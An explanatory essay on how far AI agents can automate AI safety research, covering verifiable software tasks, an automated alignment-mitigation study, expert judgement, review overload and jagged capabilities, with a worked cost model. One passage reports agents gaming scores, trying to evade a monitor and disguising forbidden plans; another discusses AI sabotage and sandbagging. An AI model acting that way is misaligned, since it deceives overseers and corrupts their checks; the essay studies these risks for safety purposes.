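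The safer way to lower c is to pick tasks that are cheap to check in the first place.

### Large software projects that test themselves

The most favourable tasks are those whose results a computer can test quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) describes two such projects, each of which would take people 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the programs came close to a fairly complex commercial product in some respects and possibly beat it, though it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

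As of March 2026, Redwood Research guessed that agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take a person between a month and several years half the time, if the tasks needed no new ideas. Agents could complete only much shorter tasks nine times out of ten.

Models benefit from easily checked tasks both in training and while they work, when they can test their own output and fix mistakes. Some tasks are easy for a developer to score in training but impossible for the model to check while it works. Redwood Research thinks models perform worse on these tasks than on ones they can check themselves, and that the further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. So when choosing tasks for an assistant, it helps to know whether the assistant can run the test itself.

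The same agents did much worse on other tasks. On an AI research task that people had already optimised heavily, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by tinkering. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. On small safety projects, they completed pieces of work that would take a person from a day to a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was their judgement, since they often thought something was good when it wasn't. One remedy was to have them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which meant a lot of low-value work.

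According to Redwood Research, not much of today's AI research is easy to check in this sense. The tasks that are include writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification and building well-specified internal tools. Speeding up a full-scale training run isn't easy to check, because testing the result takes an expensive experiment. These are one researcher's assessments, and outsiders can't verify them because the post doesn't identify the two software projects.

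### Ten measurable alignment failures

Anthropic came closer to automating safety research in August 2026. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any results, train the small model for about half an hour, and receive a score.

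Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
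| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for unnecessary advantage | 41% |
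| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

All ten methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that was never mentioned to the agents, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. People did little checking of individual methods. They mainly chose the benchmarks and read sample questions and answers from each one, which they had to do only once for all 1,601 methods the agents produced. For work like this, c falls as the number of attempts rises.

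For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching.

The comparison strongly favoured the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score after each one, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The best of 150 noisy scores will also overstate how good the method is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

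The agents also cost less than the researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't help them. Where a score is available, an assistant may need little human judgement about which method to try.

The study's check on side effects was weak. It rejected a method only if the model clearly got worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, and there were so few test questions that a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, which someone who looked only at the pass mark would have missed.

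The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten copied the format of a benchmark into their training data while trying to evade the monitor, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that approved methods (some did both). None of the reported methods came from cheating. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, where they still tended to admit what they were doing.

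Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of Leike's plan to have each system align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through little of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 improved the model on the same automated audit that measured the result, and the audit covered only the ten failures, while the released model's training had to cover everything else as well.

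### Research that only experts can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They look at a score | Making a model deceive less often on a benchmark |
| Normal science | They assess the experiment and its interpretation, then test further predictions | Finding out why a training method makes a model more honest |
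| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Judging whether a safety plan would work for a much stronger model |

Anthropic's ten tasks belong in the top row. The shadow evaluations, whose agents wrote two rejected papers, are closest to the second row. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of telling good work from bad in physics and biology, where experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in predicting the future, where experts still disagree. Some alignment work is like that, especially when people have to judge it before any test is possible.

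People also judge research by who did it. They trust a colleague's result partly because they know how she works and have good reason to think she is trying to get it right. Carlsmith calls this judging the process instead of the output. With an AI system, it means using the system's behaviour on tasks people can check to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. Uneven skills make that prediction riskier, because people can't infer much about a system's judgement from its excellent coding.

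Even an AI system with no bad intentions could mislead people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a laboratory that uses AI agents to estimate how likely the next model is to be secretly working against its developers. The estimate depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that the research would contain errors that nobody notices, and the laboratory might release a dangerous model because of a convincing but wrong assessment. Combining many studies would partly cancel out random mistakes, but not a mistake that agents keep making and reviewers keep accepting.

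Deliberate sabotage is worse, because the system would choose the mistakes its reviewers are least likely to catch. It could also hold back, doing mediocre work when it was capable of much better. Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with this:

- Use systems that don't have long-term goals of their own, perhaps by giving them only short, limited tasks.
- Develop tests and training methods that detect or prevent such scheming.
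- Accept that the system may be scheming, and use it only for work that people can check thoroughly, while blocking its other routes to doing harm.

He regards the last as frightening and at best temporary. It also leaves conceptual research to people, because checks on that work are the weakest.

Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical alignment research first, then use the results to build better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on how well people judge an argument when AI systems debate it. He is cautiously optimistic that building a first trustworthy automated researcher won't take major conceptual advances. If it does, and people need AI help to make those advances, the plan is circular. Some alignment researchers he has talked to think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, and others think it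 is basically irrelevant.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that an automated researcher would notice new kinds of problems as well as familiar ones. He argued that noticing something slightly off is a creative act, and that people are unusually good at it. He also thought that automated searches make this problem worse. When developers train a model to stop doing whatever a search finds, they select for behavior the search can't find.

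He had the same worry about OpenAI's plan to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them, because the team could plant only the kinds of misalignment it had thought of. Mowshowitz expected mistakes to build up, as in a game of telephone, if each system aligned the next as Leike proposed.

Mowshowitz gave no measurements for this argument, but the Anthropic study partly fits it. The study's agents could work only on failures that already had a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues list new or rare failures as the first way their approach could break down. The agents also stayed close to the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy relied on one published technique.

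The agents did this partly by default. When Chen and colleagues had them discard any method that an AI judge found unoriginal, the judge's novelty score for the winning method on sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The more original method did worse in open-ended audits on sycophancy, but the equivalent method for power seeking did much better. So current systems can produce unusual fixes when people ask for them. The study did not test Mowshowitz's claim, which is about noticing a fault that nobody has described yet.

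A laboratory can plan around the claim without deciding whether it is true. It can have AI systems search the records for every known kind of fault while people read samples without a checklist.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

That division of labour depends on people actually reading, and the evidence from software companies is discouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose head of technology announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

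By the tenth month, output per engineer and the number of pull requests each reviewer handled had both nearly doubled. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing more of the changes than people were, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

Developers did not undo or repair merged changes more often than before, so reducing human review seems not to have caused problems at the company. But this is one company, and an unusually enthusiastic one. Software also has users who complain when a feature breaks. A wrong conclusion in a safety study may never produce a complaint, so a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that the study is right.

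All this happened when output only doubled. A research group that went 50 times faster would need to cut the time it spends on each result far more. Reviewers tend to turn to AI for help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and that between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of changes may be pushing developers to use AI this way. AI reviewers may well catch most ordinary mistakes, but a copy of the model that did the work is likely to have the same blind spots.

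Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has grown while human review comments per line have declined. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

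They propose that independent auditors choose pieces of finished work, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI, much as in a thesis defense. The team would need to understand the design and what the code does thoroughly, and know the findings well, but it would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows. If the team failed, any work or release that depended on the result would stop until the team had fixed the problem.

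Auditors would look at only some of the work, so the audits would take modest effort. The possibility of an audit might also lead people to read the rest of the work more carefully. Passing an audit would not show that a result is correct, since a team can understand its work and still believe a mistaken result. The proposal is also new and untested, so nobody knows how many teams would fail.

### Users who cannot see the weak spots

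Checking is easier if people know where a system is likely to go wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with management consultants and GPT-4 in 2023, in the experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher, compared with those working without it. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier test improved by 43%, and the rest by 17%.

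The researchers also wanted a task on which the model would fail and people would succeed. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that it was hard to find one. On the task they chose, the model gave a wrong but convincing answer. Consultants without AI got it right 84% of the time, and those with AI only 60% to 70%.

The result shows that skilled professionals working in their own field could do worse with an assistant because they did not notice when it was wrong. It does not show how often current models fail, because GPT-4 is long out of date and the task was chosen to fool it.

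Gans (2026) explains in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* why average test scores are a poor guide for such users. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, with pylons where the model knows the answer and planks where it has to guess. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A user who tolerates spans of up to 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on its average span.

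In the full model, the pylons are scattered at random along a line with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error is a sixth of the gap the task falls in, or 1/(3λ) on average. Someone who can't see the gaps should use the system only if 1/(3λ) is at most q, the largest expected error the user can tolerate. This tolerance is high when little is at stake or the answer is easy to verify. If λ is 1, the expected error is a third, so a user with q = 0.5 should rely on the system and one with q = 0.2 should not.

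A stronger model has more pylons. Doubling their number cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. So progress makes failures smaller but no easier to foresee. A user who can see the pylons does better immediately, by crossing the short spans and staying off the long ones. Gans shows that learning where the pylons are by trial and error is slow when there are many kinds of task.

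The model assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line. Research may be worse, because a new question is by definition some distance from what anybody knows. But experts can sometimes see a gap at a glance. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, a 2024 post, a researcher on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety complained that the models of the time, though useful for programming, produced "just garbage" on the researcher's own subject. The researcher advised building tools with safety researchers who have their own approach to the problem, so that the AI has something definite to speed up. Such researchers are also best placed to notice bad answers.

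### A worked decision

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety team has measured an AI system's skills against those of its own researchers. In standard deviations, the system scored +3 for knowing the literature, +2 for coding, 0 for designing experiments, −0.5 for reading results and −2 for research judgement. The crossing point is still some way off. The team has 1,000 hours of work to do this year and is considering the system for three tasks.

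| | Make the training code faster | Reduce sycophancy in a model | Judge whether the next model is safe to use as a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours people would need (T) | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Main skills needed | Coding | Designing experiments, reading results | Reading results, research judgement |
| How people would check | Compare the old and new code on the same inputs | Hidden benchmark, plus reading samples | Argue about it |
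| Checking time as a share of T (c) | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance the system is wrong where a person would be right (r) | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance the check catches the error (d) | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Hours lost if it doesn't (L) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Net hours saved | 349 | 165 | −5,562 |

The last row comes from

net hours saved = T × (1 − c) − r × d × T − r × (1 − d) × L

The team saves the time it would have spent on the task, minus the time spent checking. If a check catches an error, people redo the task, and if the check misses the error, the team bears all the consequences. For the training code, the net saving is 392 − 38 − 5 = 349 hours.

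The team should give the AI the first two tasks, have people check the results, and keep the third task for people. People then spend 8 hours checking the code, 50 checking the sycophancy work and 100 on the safety judgement, 158 hours in all, so the year's work goes 6.3 times faster. Without the two checks it would go 10 times faster, but the team's saving net of mistakes would fall from 514 hours to 200. The saving on the code would fall from 349 hours to 300, and the sycophancy work would go from saving 165 hours to losing 100.

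People would keep doing the third task for some time after the crossing point. Suppose the system improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time where a person would be right. With the same poor check, handing the task over would still lose the team about 90 hours, because a missed error wastes so much time. The check would have to catch about three quarters of the errors for the team to break even. If the system might be choosing its errors to get past the check, the team can't rely on the measured error rate or the check's catch rate, however good the system's record on the other two tasks.

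The system's strong skills can still help with the safety judgement. It could search the literature for evidence against the team's conclusion and list objections, which someone could look up or dismiss within minutes. The team would have to avoid treating a short list as reassurance, and its own people would still need to look for problems that nobody had written about.
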